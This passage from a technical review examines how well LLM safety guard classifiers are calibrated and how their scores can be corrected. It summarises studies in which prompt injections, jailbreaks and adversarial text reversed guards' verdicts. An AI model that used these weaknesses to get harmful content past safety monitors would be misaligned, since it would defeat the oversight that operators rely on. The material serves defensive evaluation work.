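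To correct this, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to move its scores for a set of paraphrases toward a single target score. The method needs no human labels. Using the average as the target made the guards rate too many texts as safe, so they used a lower target when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest. Depending on the guard, the average share of responses with a reversed verdict fell by 45% to 81%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth.

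ECE fell by up to 40%, although the training did not target calibration. This is the best evidence that sensitivity to wording contributes to miscalibration. But the training might improve calibration simply by making scores less extreme. Pulling the scores of a set of paraphrases toward a shared target removes some extreme scores, which lowers an overconfident guard's ECE even if the guard still relies on the same cues. Conversely, recalibrating the scores afterwards reduced the variation between paraphrases, which suggests that both methods work partly by making scores less extreme.

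The gains were also uneven on unfamiliar writing styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. After training, the large Llama Guard 3 reversed fewer of its "unsafe" verdicts, but it reversed its verdict on 10.0% of the responses it had rated clearly safe, up from 6.5%.

*UniGuard* (2026) describes a training penalty for overconfidence. The guard sees the same request in several formats, and the penalty compares its confidence in one format with the average probability it gives the correct label in the others. Suppose the guard is 95% confident about a request in plain text but gives the correct label only 60% and 50% in two other formats. The average is 55%, so the penalty pushes the 95% down. The penalty is larger for too much confidence than for too little, because an operator can send uncertain cases to a reviewer. The penalty lowers excess confidence whatever the cause, so a better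 ECE would not show that surface cues had caused the overconfidence.

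## Jailbreaks and unfamiliar inputs

A guard's score reflects how often similar texts were harmful in its training data. If 90% of the training texts that ask for code to exploit a software flaw were harmful, the guard learns to score such requests at about 0.9. On a service for security professionals, perhaps 20% of these requests are harmful, but the guard still scores them at 0.9. Conversely, a harmful request with none of the features that accompanied harm in training gets a low score, as an ordinary harmless text would.

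Unfamiliar inputs can shift the scores or blur them. A shift moves harmful and harmless texts up or down together, so the old threshold is in the wrong place but the ranking survives. Blurring brings the scores of harmful and harmless texts closer together, and then no threshold restores the old error rates. (A change in prevalence makes scores too high or too low as probabilities, but it leaves both error rates at a given threshold unchanged.)

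When a study reports only one operating point per test set, a measure from signal detection theory called d′ ("d-prime") helps to tell a shift from a blur:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-block rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ assumes that harmful and harmless scores, suitably rescaled, form two bell curves of equal width, and it gives the distance between their centers in standard deviations. Under that assumption, moving the threshold changes recall and the false-block rate but not d′.

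### New languages

In Meta's own test, Llama Guard 4 had much lower recall in seven non-English languages than in English (43% against 69%), but it also blocked fewer harmless responses. On this evidence, the guard separates harmful from harmless responses about equally well in both groups (d′ is 1.72 for English and 1.70 for the other languages), but its scores outside English are about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower. A lower threshold for those languages would then raise recall to the English level, at about the English false-block rate.

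A plausible cause is that the guard is worse at detecting suspicious wording in languages that are rarer in its training data, which would lower the scores of harmful and harmless texts alike. But the averages may hide a language in which the ranking collapses, and the two bell curves of equal width are an assumption made for convenience. The result also doesn't show how well calibrated the guard is in each language. Liu and colleagues and Lek and colleagues both report expected calibration error (ECE) by benchmark, not by language.

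### New kinds of harm

The ranking itself gets worse when the guard's policy does not describe the type of harm. One such harm is injection, which affects AI agents (language models that use tools such as email or payment software). An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent may carry it out.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on two small sets. On 60 hand-picked agent actions, the guard flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the harmless actions. On items from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, it flagged 54% of the 35 injected instructions and 10% of the 97 ordinary user tasks. The d′ falls from 2.4 to 1.4, so the guard is worse at separating harmful from harmless inputs on the AgentDojo items. At that d′, it would have to block more than a third of the harmless tasks to catch 85% of the injections. With only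 35 injections, the true recall could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%, which is still well below 85%.

Ray attributes the drop to the guard's categories, which describe harmful content and only partly cover violations by agents. An instruction to forward a document is harmless if it came from the user but harmful if it was planted in a web page. The AgentDojo items were instructions without any history, so some of them contained nothing that could have revealed the problem.

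Another experiment by Ray tested whether models consider the source of an instruction when they score risk. It used 123 pairs of identical actions, with the instruction coming from the trusted user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model gave equal scores in every pair. Models can therefore use this information if they receive it and are large enough, though Ray did not run Llama Guard 3 on the pairs.

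POLY-GUARD, the benchmark that Kang and colleagues built from published policies, covers a wider range of domains. The table gives recall in percent for five of the 19 moderators they tested.

| Guard | Messaging | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 81.6 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 90.0 | 79.3 |
| WildGuard | 85.1 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 86.2 | 72.7 |
| Aegis Defensive | 70.6 | 60.9 | 36.2 | 80.8 | 62.4 |
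| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 75.9 | 3.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 29.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 51.9 | 10.5 |

Llama Guard 4 catches three-quarters of the cybersecurity violations but almost none of the EU AI Act violations, such as subliminal manipulation and bias in insurance, which its 14 harm categories largely leave out. Many of its "safe" verdicts may be correct under Meta's policy, but an operator who has to enforce the AI Act would count them as misses.

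Developers can narrow such gaps with training. The Llama Guard series' average F1 score on rules drawn from Instagram's policies rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, and its score on misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. But F1 on hate speech, a familiar harm, fell from 0.78 in Llama Guard 3 to 0.73 in Llama Guard 4.

Most guards that Kang and colleagues compared did better on conversations than on single statements or requests, by more than 5 points of F1 on average. An operator who measures a guard on single prompts therefore can't assume that the results hold for long conversations.

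### New wording of known harms

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safety rules. The underlying request is often familiar, but the wording differs from most of the safety classifier's training data.

Liu and colleagues tested guards on a HarmBench set of jailbreak prompts from several attack methods and the chatbots' responses to them. ECE was generally higher on the prompts than on the responses. The team suggests that jailbreaks change the prompts more than the responses, which fits the fact that a harmful answer often reads much the same however the user obtained it.

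Their most striking result is for WildGuard, which had an F1 score of 92.8% on the adversarial prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt its reliability in deployment. However, most of that calibration error must come from underconfidence, not confident errors. An F1 of 92.8% allows an error rate of at most 13.4%, which is the rate if every prompt is harmful. Overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the error rate, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

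WildGuard may have recognized most of the jailbreaks but given them scores only moderately above 0.5. An operator who had raised the threshold to 0.9 to avoid false blocks would then miss many of them, despite the high F1. Alternatively, Liu and colleagues may have computed the verdicts and the confidences under different settings, as other results in the same study suggest. In that case, we can learn little about WildGuard from the 34.9%.

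Kang and colleagues give clearer evidence that attacks can reverse verdicts. They took harmful examples that five guards had all caught, added text intended to mislead the guards, and refined it automatically. The share that each guard then missed was:

| Guard | Missed after the attack |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| Moderator based on GPT-4o | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 77.6% |
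| Granite Guardian (5B) | 92.8% |

Good calibration on ordinary benchmarks does not predict robustness to jailbreaks. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, WildGuard and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had similar average ECEs, but after the jailbreak attack Granite Guardian missed nearly five times as many examples as WildGuard. WildGuard was trained on many prompts written to deceive a classifier, so the attacks were probably closer to its training data than to Granite Guardian's.

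On the AI Act examples, the attacks succeeded less often for practices that the law bans outright than for those it regulates less strictly. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because the severe categories have clearer meanings. General-purpose models used as judges are also vulnerable. When Ray added a short misleading claim to the 35 injected instructions, the miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models.

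Changes in wording that involve no deception can also make guards perform worse. Lek and colleagues padded prompts with harmless filler and moved the decisive phrase to the beginning, middle or end. LLaDA-Guard's F1 stayed close to its peak wherever the phrase appeared, while several ordinary guards did much worse when the phrase came early in a long prompt. The team divided each guard's F1 by its own best value, so the scores are relative, and they measure the guards' verdicts rather than their calibration.

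Lek and colleagues repeated their experiment on all of XSTest, revealing each prompt from left to right in steps of 10%. Ordinary guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain within one step. If a short fragment can cause nearly the whole score, a rewording that removes it may lead the guard to classify the text as safe with high confidence.

### Responses from unfamiliar chatbots

Chatbots differ in how they refuse, hedge and comply, so a guard trained on one chatbot's responses may misjudge another's. Liu and colleagues measured ECE separately on the responses from each of ten chatbots in their jailbreak set, all from around 2023. The table shows averages calculated from their results.

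| Guard | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | 3.0% (Qwen) | 30.1% (Solar) | 18.7% |
| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) | 19.8% |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama) | 6.4% (Qwen) | 26.7% (Koala) | 20.1% |
| MD-Judge | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) | 21.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8% (Qwen) | 39.4% (Zephyr) | 24.8% |
| Aegis Permissive | 17.4% (Qwen) | 36.3% (Starling) | 27.6% |
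| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1% (Qwen) | 36.5% (Koala) | 27.8% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.2% (Solar) | 40.8% (Llama 2) | 31.4% |
| Llama Guard | 10.5% (Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) | 31.7% |

Liu and colleagues point out that the Aegis guards were trained on responses by Mistral and the Llama Guards on responses by Meta's internal models, while WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers were trained on more diverse responses. These three have the lowest average ECE. But the HarmBench team validated its classifiers on this same test set during training, which gives them an advantage. WildGuard is a fairer test of diverse training, and its average is less than 2 points better than MD-Judge's. Its ECE also varies by 28 points between chatbots, compared with 19 for Llama Guard 3. Diverse training may therefore lower the average error without making calibration more consistent between chatbots.

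Some of the variation comes from the small number of responses per chatbot, and some probably comes from differences in how often the chatbots complied. The original Llama Guard had both its lowest ECE and its lowest F1 (44.4) on responses from Llama 2. If Llama 2 refused most attacks, a "safe" verdict would usually be right, which would keep ECE low, and F1 would depend on the few harmful responses.

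Guards also judge a response partly by the prompt that precedes it, so they can wrongly flag a chatbot's harmless answers to unsafe requests. When Lek and colleagues paired the same safe responses with unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share judged unsafe rose by 21 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. The increases already reported for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were larger.

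The average unsafe score rose by almost as much as the share of unsafe verdicts: 21 and 14 points for the two Llama Guards, 29 for WildGuard and 39 for Qwen3Guard. Most of the reversed verdicts seem to have gone from a confident "safe" to a confident "unsafe", because scores that only just crossed the 0.5 threshold would have raised the average much less. For LLaDA-Guard, the average score rose by 10 points and the share of unsafe verdicts by 6, which suggests more gradual changes.

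In Liu and colleagues' test with blank responses, Llama Guard's judgments depended more on the prompt with each generation. After unsafe prompts, the average probability of "safe" fell from 29.0% for the first version to 21.5% for the second and 16.4% for the third, while after safe prompts it hardly changed.

### Uncertain scores and confident errors

Suppose a guard gives a phishing request a score of 0.91, and a rewording lowers the score to 0.55. The guard still blocks the request at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold above 0.55 it would allow the request, but a check that sends every verdict with a confidence below 0.9 to a reviewer would catch it. If the rewording lowers the score to 0.04, the guard allows the request with a confidence of 0.96, and the check doesn't send it to a reviewer.

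In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers that count words and character sequences on jailbreaks from four public sources, then tested them on jailbreaks from five others. The classifiers confidently scored 72% of the attacks from the new sources as harmless, so these attacks never reached the stronger model meant to handle doubtful cases.

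No classifier of this type had an F1 above 0.43 on the new sources. Since 97% of the test set were attacks, this implies a recall of at most about 28%, so nearly all the misses must have been confident. Majhi and colleagues explain that these classifiers give almost no weight to words absent from the training sources. They also gave the classifiers eight features that do not depend on vocabulary, such as length and the share of punctuation, but these did not prevent the failure. One classifier type had recalibrated scores, but the recalibration evidently did not carry over to the new sources.

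Kang and colleagues describe three of the five unfamiliar attack sources, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, as mostly straightforward, explicitly unsafe requests. Classifiers trained on elaborate jailbreaks apparently missed plain harmful requests because those requests lacked the vocabulary of jailbreaks.

The same classifiers performed well on text with distorted spelling. The best of them scored more than 26 F1 points higher on it than a fine-tuned version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, although the two were about equal on undistorted text. The distorted data included a training portion, so the classifiers may have been trained on similar distortions.

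Guard models use far more than word counts, so the 72% does not carry over to them. Their scores on nearly empty input give some indication of which way they would err. In Liu and colleagues' test, WildGuard gave a single space a "safe" probability of 99.5% and Llama Guard 2 gave it 98.9%, but Aegis Defensive gave it only 29.4%. If an unfamiliar text contains nothing that a guard associates with harm, the guard's score may stay close to its score for nearly empty input. WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 would then wrongly rate an unfamiliar harmful text as safe with high confidence, while Aegis Defensive would block it, along with many unfamiliar harmless texts.

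Changing the input from a single space to the word "unsafe" shifted the guards' predictions by different amounts. Llama Guard 2's "safe" probability fell only to 83.5%, while Aegis Defensive's fell to 9.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that this one word can make many guards confidently predict "unsafe", but it reversed only two of the six guards' verdicts. A third guard, Aegis Defensive, also confidently predicted "unsafe", but it had already judged the single space unsafe.

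### Detecting unfamiliar input

A confidence check can catch errors on unfamiliar inputs if something else lowers the confidence first. Suppose a detector estimates the probability u that an input is unfamiliar. If s is the guard's score and r is the share of unfamiliar inputs that are harmful, the rules of probability give:

adjusted score = (1 − u) × s + u × r

For example, suppose a guard gives a text a score of 0.02, the detector gives u = 0.6, and the share of unfamiliar inputs that are harmful is r = 0.30. The adjusted score is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.19. Confidence in "safe" falls from 98% to 81%, below the 90% cut-off, which triggers a review. The formula assumes that the guard's score is uninformative on unfamiliar inputs and calibrated on the rest. The operator also has to guess r, and attackers can change it.

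One way to estimate u is to measure how improbable the text is under a language model. Majhi and colleagues list this method among existing defenses against jailbreaks. It can detect strings of nonsense characters, but it can miss a fluent jailbreak because the text looks like normal prose. Harmless text in a rare language may also look improbable.

LLaDA-Guard could signal that a text is unfamiliar without extra training, because it estimates how likely the text is under each of the labels "safe" and "unsafe". A text that is unlikely under both labels is probably unfamiliar. Lek and colleagues use only the difference between the two estimates, which discards this information. A text with a log-likelihood of −300 under one label and −302 under the other gets the same score as a text of equal length with −30 and −32.

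Another option is to compare classifiers that work in different ways and treat disagreement as a warning. Majhi and colleagues found that only 23% of the errors of a word-counting classifier and a small neural network overlapped. They measured this on familiar sources, but the overlap may be larger on inputs unfamiliar to both classifiers.

An operator can also paraphrase the input and check whether the verdict changes. Pinneri and Louizos's results suggest that this is better at catching false alarms than misses, because paraphrases often reversed a clear "unsafe" verdict but almost never a clear "safe" one.

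## Correcting the scores after training

Recalibration adjusts a trained guard's scores without retraining it. An operator collects labeled texts, compares the guard's scores with the labels, and finds a formula that turns each score into a more accurate one.

Most of these formulas use g, the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". The original unsafe score is s = sigmoid(g), so an operator who has only the score can recover g = ln(s / (1 − s)), unless rounding has turned s into exactly 0 or 1.

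### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every gap by one positive number T, the temperature:

new score = sigmoid(g / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls all scores toward 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them toward 0 or 1. In the example of ten prompts, a temperature of 2 lowers the score of the pipe-bomb request from 0.97 to 0.85 and that of the Linux question from 0.78 to 0.65. It raises the score of the threatening note from 0.38 to 0.44 and that of the lentil soup recipe from 0.01 to 0.09.

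Temperature scaling never changes the ranking, because dividing all the gaps by the same positive number T keeps them in the same order. It also changes no verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so the miss rate and the false-block rate there stay the same. A score is at least 0.5 exactly when the gap is zero or positive, and dividing by T doesn't change the gap's sign. Any other threshold must be chosen again, because scores can cross it. For example, the pipe-bomb request no longer reaches 0.9.

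A program finds T by computing the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the labeled sample for many temperatures and keeping the temperature with the lowest NLL. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* introduced temperature scaling in 2017 as a simpler form of Platt scaling, a 1999 method.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

new score = sigmoid(a × g + b)

Temperature scaling is the case where a = 1/T and b = 0. The extra term b shifts all the gaps up or down, which corrects a guard's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe".

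Suppose a guard gives 100 texts a score of 0.9, of which 80 are harmful, and another 100 texts a score of 0.1, of which 5 are harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies 175 of the 200 correctly. The best temperature is 1.13, which changes the scores to 0.875 and 0.125. The guard's confidence in its verdicts now equals its accuracy of 0.875, so the usual expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet both scores are 7.5 percentage points too high. Platt scaling with a = 0.985 and b = −0.78 gives the correct scores of 0.80 and 0.05. It also changes some verdicts, because texts that originally scored between 0.50 and 0.69 now score below 0.5. It keeps the texts in the same order as long as a is positive.

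### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher old score should never lead to a lower new one. As *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes it, the method finds the non-decreasing step function f that minimizes the squared error, where y_i is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one:

sum of (f(s_i) − y_i)²

A program can do this by going through the texts from the lowest score to the highest and averaging the labels of neighbors (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) wherever a harmful text comes before a harmless one. In the ten prompts, the threatening note (0.38) comes before the question about cleaners (0.45), and the nerve-agent story (0.66) comes before the Linux question (0.78). All four get a new score of 0.5. The four prompts with lower scores get 0, and the two with the highest scores get 1.

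The Brier score falls from 0.137 to 0.100, but this is measured on the same ten prompts that the program used for the fit. The new scores also include probabilities of 0 or 1 based on only a few examples, and four prompts that the guard had ranked are now tied.

Histogram binning divides the scores into fixed ranges, or bins. *Local Calibration* (2021) describes the version for confidence, which replaces each confidence in a bin with the share of correct verdicts there. For an unsafe score, the program uses the share of harmful texts in the bin. With bins 0.2 wide, the question about gas in the First World War (0.21) shares a bin with the threatening note and rises to 0.5. The question about cleaners is alone in its bin and drops to 0, so the two questions swap places in the ranking.

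*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* treats isotonic regression as a more general form of binning that chooses the bin boundaries and the new scores together. Both methods can change a classifier's verdicts. *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) found that they rarely did so in its experiments, which did not involve safety.

### Contextual and batch calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, then divides each verdict's probability on a text by its probability on the blank input and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the original Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a probability of 75.5% for "safe" and 24.5% for "unsafe". For a text with an unsafe score of 0.38, the division gives 0.62 / 0.755 = 0.82 for "safe" and 0.38 / 0.245 = 1.55 for "unsafe", so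 the new unsafe score is 1.55 / 2.37 = 0.65.

This is the same as subtracting the blank input's gap from every gap, so it keeps the ranking but can change many verdicts. The method assumes that a blank input should score 0.5. That makes sense when a model favors one answer for reasons unrelated to the text, but a blank message is harmless, so a good guard model should classify it as safe.

Batch calibration replaces the blank input with an average over a batch of unlabeled texts from the traffic. Liu and colleagues subtract the logarithm of that average from the logarithm of each probability. (Their formula for the average has a minus sign that must be a misprint, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.) If m is the average unsafe score in the batch, a text that scored m now scores 0.5. When m is 0.02, every text that scored above 0.02 is therefore labeled unsafe. The method suits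 only traffic in which about half the texts are harmful.

| Method | New score | Data needed | Ranking | Verdicts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | sigmoid(g / T) | labeled sample | same | same |
| Platt scaling | sigmoid(a × g + b) | labeled sample | same if a > 0 | can change |
| Isotonic regression | best non-decreasing steps | larger labeled sample | adds ties | can change |
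| Histogram binning | harmful share of the bin | larger labeled sample | can change | can change |
| Contextual calibration | sigmoid(g − g of blank input) | one blank input | same | can change |
| Batch calibration | sigmoid(g − ln(m / (1 − m))) | unlabeled batch | same | can change |

None of these methods can separate texts that have the same score, which makes them nearly useless for a reasoning guard whose scores are almost all 0 or 1.

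### Results on guard models

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on their nine guards. They fitted each temperature on the 450 prompts of XSTest and used it on all the other datasets. Their reason is that operators often have no labeled sample of the traffic they need to classify. For batch calibration, they used each whole test set as the batch.

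The table shows the average ECE in percent on the four response sets. The second column, calculated from the guards' verdicts on blank inputs, gives the factor by which contextual calibration multiplies the odds that a text is unsafe, assuming the team used the same blank inputs for the correction.

| Guard | Factor | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive | 0.4 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
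| Aegis Permissive | 1.1 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| Llama Guard | 2.7 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| WildGuard | 3.5 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| MD-Judge | 8.3 | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | 11 | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama) | 82 | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 124 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |

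Contextual calibration increased ECE for every guard with a factor above 8. The worst case was MD-Judge, which went from the best-calibrated guard on responses (11.4%) to one of the worst (33.3%). These guards are confident that a blank response is safe, and the correction treats that confidence as a bias. For Llama Guard 2, it labels any response with an unsafe score above 0.008 as unsafe. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of estimating the bias on long inputs that contain both a prompt and a response, but the size of the factor seems a simpler explanation.

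On prompts, they found that contextual calibration was the best method for most guards, because it lowered the average ECE for five of the six. But two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, and raising every score automatically improves ECE there. The next table shows the average ECE on four sets, leaving out those two and XSTest, which was used to fit temperature scaling.

| Guard | Factor | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
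|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive | 0.4 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 21.7 |
| Aegis Permissive | 1.1 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Llama Guard | 3.1 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 16.3 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 90 | 22.8 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| WildGuard | 199 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 35.7 | 22.4 |

On these sets, contextual calibration helps only the original Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive. The distortion is clearest for WildGuard. Its ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two harmful-only sets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are harmless.

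Batch calibration failed in the opposite way on the harmful-only sets, where it lowered scores that should have been close to 1. Llama Guard 3's ECE on SimpleSafetyTests rose from 7.6% to 24.9%. Batch calibration also did badly on ToxicChat, where 13% of the prompts are harmful, raising Aegis Permissive's ECE from 8.2% to 27.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the unequal shares of harmful texts caused these failures, and the formula supports this explanation.

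Temperature scaling worsened calibration the least, but it also improved it little. On responses, it lowered average ECE by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight guards and raised it by 3.1 points for MD-Judge. On jailbreak prompts, average ECE across six guards fell only from 50.8% to 49.1%. On the responses to those prompts, Llama Guard 3 improved from 20.8% to 8.8%, but MD-Judge and both Aegis guards got worse. These are the three guards the team had not found overconfident, so a temperature that softened their scores on XSTest probably made them underconfident elsewhere.

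### Why one temperature worked better for general-purpose models

Hu had much better results with temperature scaling on six general-purpose models. He fitted one temperature per model on a random half of about 1,400 texts, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The table gives averages over the splits, and the range after each temperature is one standard deviation.

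| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 ± 0.2 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 2.8 times |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 6.0 times |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 ± 0.3 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 3.5 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 ± 0.3 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 5.0 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 ± 0.4 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 4.1 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 ± 1.2 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 3.2 times |

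These temperatures are large. At T = 9, a gap of 10 gives an unsafe score of 0.75 instead of 0.99995. Llama-3.1-8B still has an ECE above 10% after temperature scaling. It flags 85% of harmless texts, which no temperature can correct.

The results probably differ mainly because Hu's fitting data matched the test data more closely than Liu and colleagues' did. Both of Hu's halves contain the same seven benchmarks in about the same proportions. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest, where Llama Guard 3 is wrong on 9.6% of prompts, and applied it to Aegis, where it is wrong on 29%. A temperature that lowers confidence to about 90% is far too low for a dataset where accuracy is 71%.

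They also tested this explanation on the three Llama Guards, fitting the temperature on 100 examples from the training part of WildGuardMix and measuring ECE on the test part. For the original Llama Guard, this temperature reduced ECE on prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the XSTest temperature reduced it to 26.0%. Across the three guards, the WildGuardMix temperature reduced ECE by 20% to 30% on prompts and by 18% to 23% on responses. The XSTest temperature had increased ECE on responses for Llama Guard 2 and 3.

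Even so, these reductions are far smaller than the 64% to 83% that Hu reports, so matching the data explains only part of the difference. The rest may have several causes:

- The original Llama Guard errs in one direction. Its error rates on the WildGuardMix prompts imply that its "unsafe" verdicts are right 93% of the time and its "safe" verdicts only 67%. A temperature lowers both confidences alike, while Platt scaling could treat them differently.
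- Liu and colleagues considered only temperatures up to 5, and five of the six general-purpose models needed more.
- Hu measured ECE on the pooled benchmarks, where too much confidence on one can cancel too little on another.

Temperature scaling also worked well for Na's ResponseGuard, a guard with a classification head. A single temperature lowered its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. He doesn't say which data he fitted the temperature on, and the 1.5% is optimistic if he used the test cases.

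### Correcting for prevalence

Scores that are well calibrated on a labeled sample are wrong for traffic with a different share of harmful texts. Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let π be the harmful share of the sample and π′ the harmful share of the traffic. If s is the score, its odds are s / (1 − s), and:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose half of the sample is harmful but only 1% of the traffic is. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9. The correction multiplies these odds by (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.5 / 0.5) = 1/99, which gives 9/99 = 1/11, so the corrected score is 1/12, or about 0.083.

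We can check this by counting. Suppose the sample has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and 90 of the harmful and 10 of the harmless ones score 0.9. Then 9% of harmful texts and 1% of harmless texts get this score. At the same rates, among 100,000 real requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, 90 harmful and 990 harmless requests would score 0.9. The harmful share of these requests is 90 / 1,080 = 0.083.

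| Score on a half-harmful sample | 10% of traffic harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The correction adds the same number to every gap (−4.6 when 1% of traffic is harmful), so it keeps the ranking. It is Platt scaling with a = 1, and needs only the labels used to estimate the two harmful shares. The scores have to be calibrated on the sample first, because the formula is only correct if the 0.9 is an accurate probability there.

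It also assumes that the texts in each class, harmless and harmful, resemble those in the traffic. This is often false for benchmarks, because many of their harmless texts are written to look dangerous. If only 0.1% of ordinary harmless requests scored 0.9, instead of 1%, the 100,000 requests would include 99 of them, and 48% of the requests with that score would be harmful, not 8%. A sample from the operator's own traffic avoids this problem.

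The operator also has to estimate the prevalence of harmful requests. If 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen requests are harmful, the true prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected value of a 0.9 score would then be between 0.04 and 0.14.

### How many labels a fit needs

The number of labels needed depends on how many values the method has to estimate. Temperature scaling estimates only one, and in the test on WildGuardMix, 100 matched examples gave better results than 450 from XSTest. A small matched sample can therefore be more useful than a larger unmatched one.

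The spread of temperatures across the random splits gives a rough idea of the precision. For Qwen2.5-32B, the standard deviation is 0.3 with about 700 labels, which understates the uncertainty because the splits overlap. With only 100 labels, it would be about 1.1 after allowing for the overlap. A gap of 10 would then become a score between roughly 0.81 and 0.89, which is good enough for many purposes.

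Accurate guards need larger samples, because most of the information about overconfidence comes from the errors. A guard that is wrong on 5% of texts makes only about five errors in a sample of 100. Platt scaling needs enough misses and enough false blocks to estimate whether the guard is biased toward allowing or blocking texts.

Histogram binning estimates the harmful share in each bin separately. Estimating a share near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 labels, and to within 5 points takes about 400. Ten bins would need 1,000 to 4,000 labels if the texts were spread evenly across them, and usually more, because guard scores are rarely spread evenly. Isotonic regression needs about as many labels, since it also has to estimate where the steps in its fitted curve fall. With a few hundred labels, temperature or Platt scaling is the safer choice.

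Random sampling from traffic is an inefficient way to collect these labels. If 1% of requests are harmful, a sample of 1,000 includes only about ten harmful ones. An operator can instead label a larger share of the high-scoring requests and weight each label to correct for the uneven sampling. The operator should leave some labels out of the fit and use them to check the corrected scores.

### Remedies during training

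Developers who train their own guard can also try to prevent overconfidence, for instance by softening the labels from 1 to 0.95 and from 0 to 0.05. The training loss with hard labels keeps falling as correct scores become more extreme, but with a softened label of 0.95, raising the score from 0.95 to 0.999 increases the loss from 0.20 to 0.35. Softening all labels equally also makes the guard less confident about clear cases such as the pipe-bomb request. Labels that reflect the actual uncertainty of each text avoid this. Among guards, ProbGuard's fractional targets come closest to such labels.

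Another way is to add a calibration penalty to the training loss, as *UniGuard* does. If c is the guard's confidence in one format of a request and r is its average probability for the correct label in the other formats, the penalty is:

w₁ × max(0, c − r − d₁)² + w₂ × max(0, r − c − d₂)²

The margins d₁ and d₂ allow small differences, and the weight w₁ is larger than w₂. With c = 0.95, r = 0.55, a margin of 0.05 and a weight of 2, the penalty is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55 − 0.05)² = 2 × 0.35² = 0.245.

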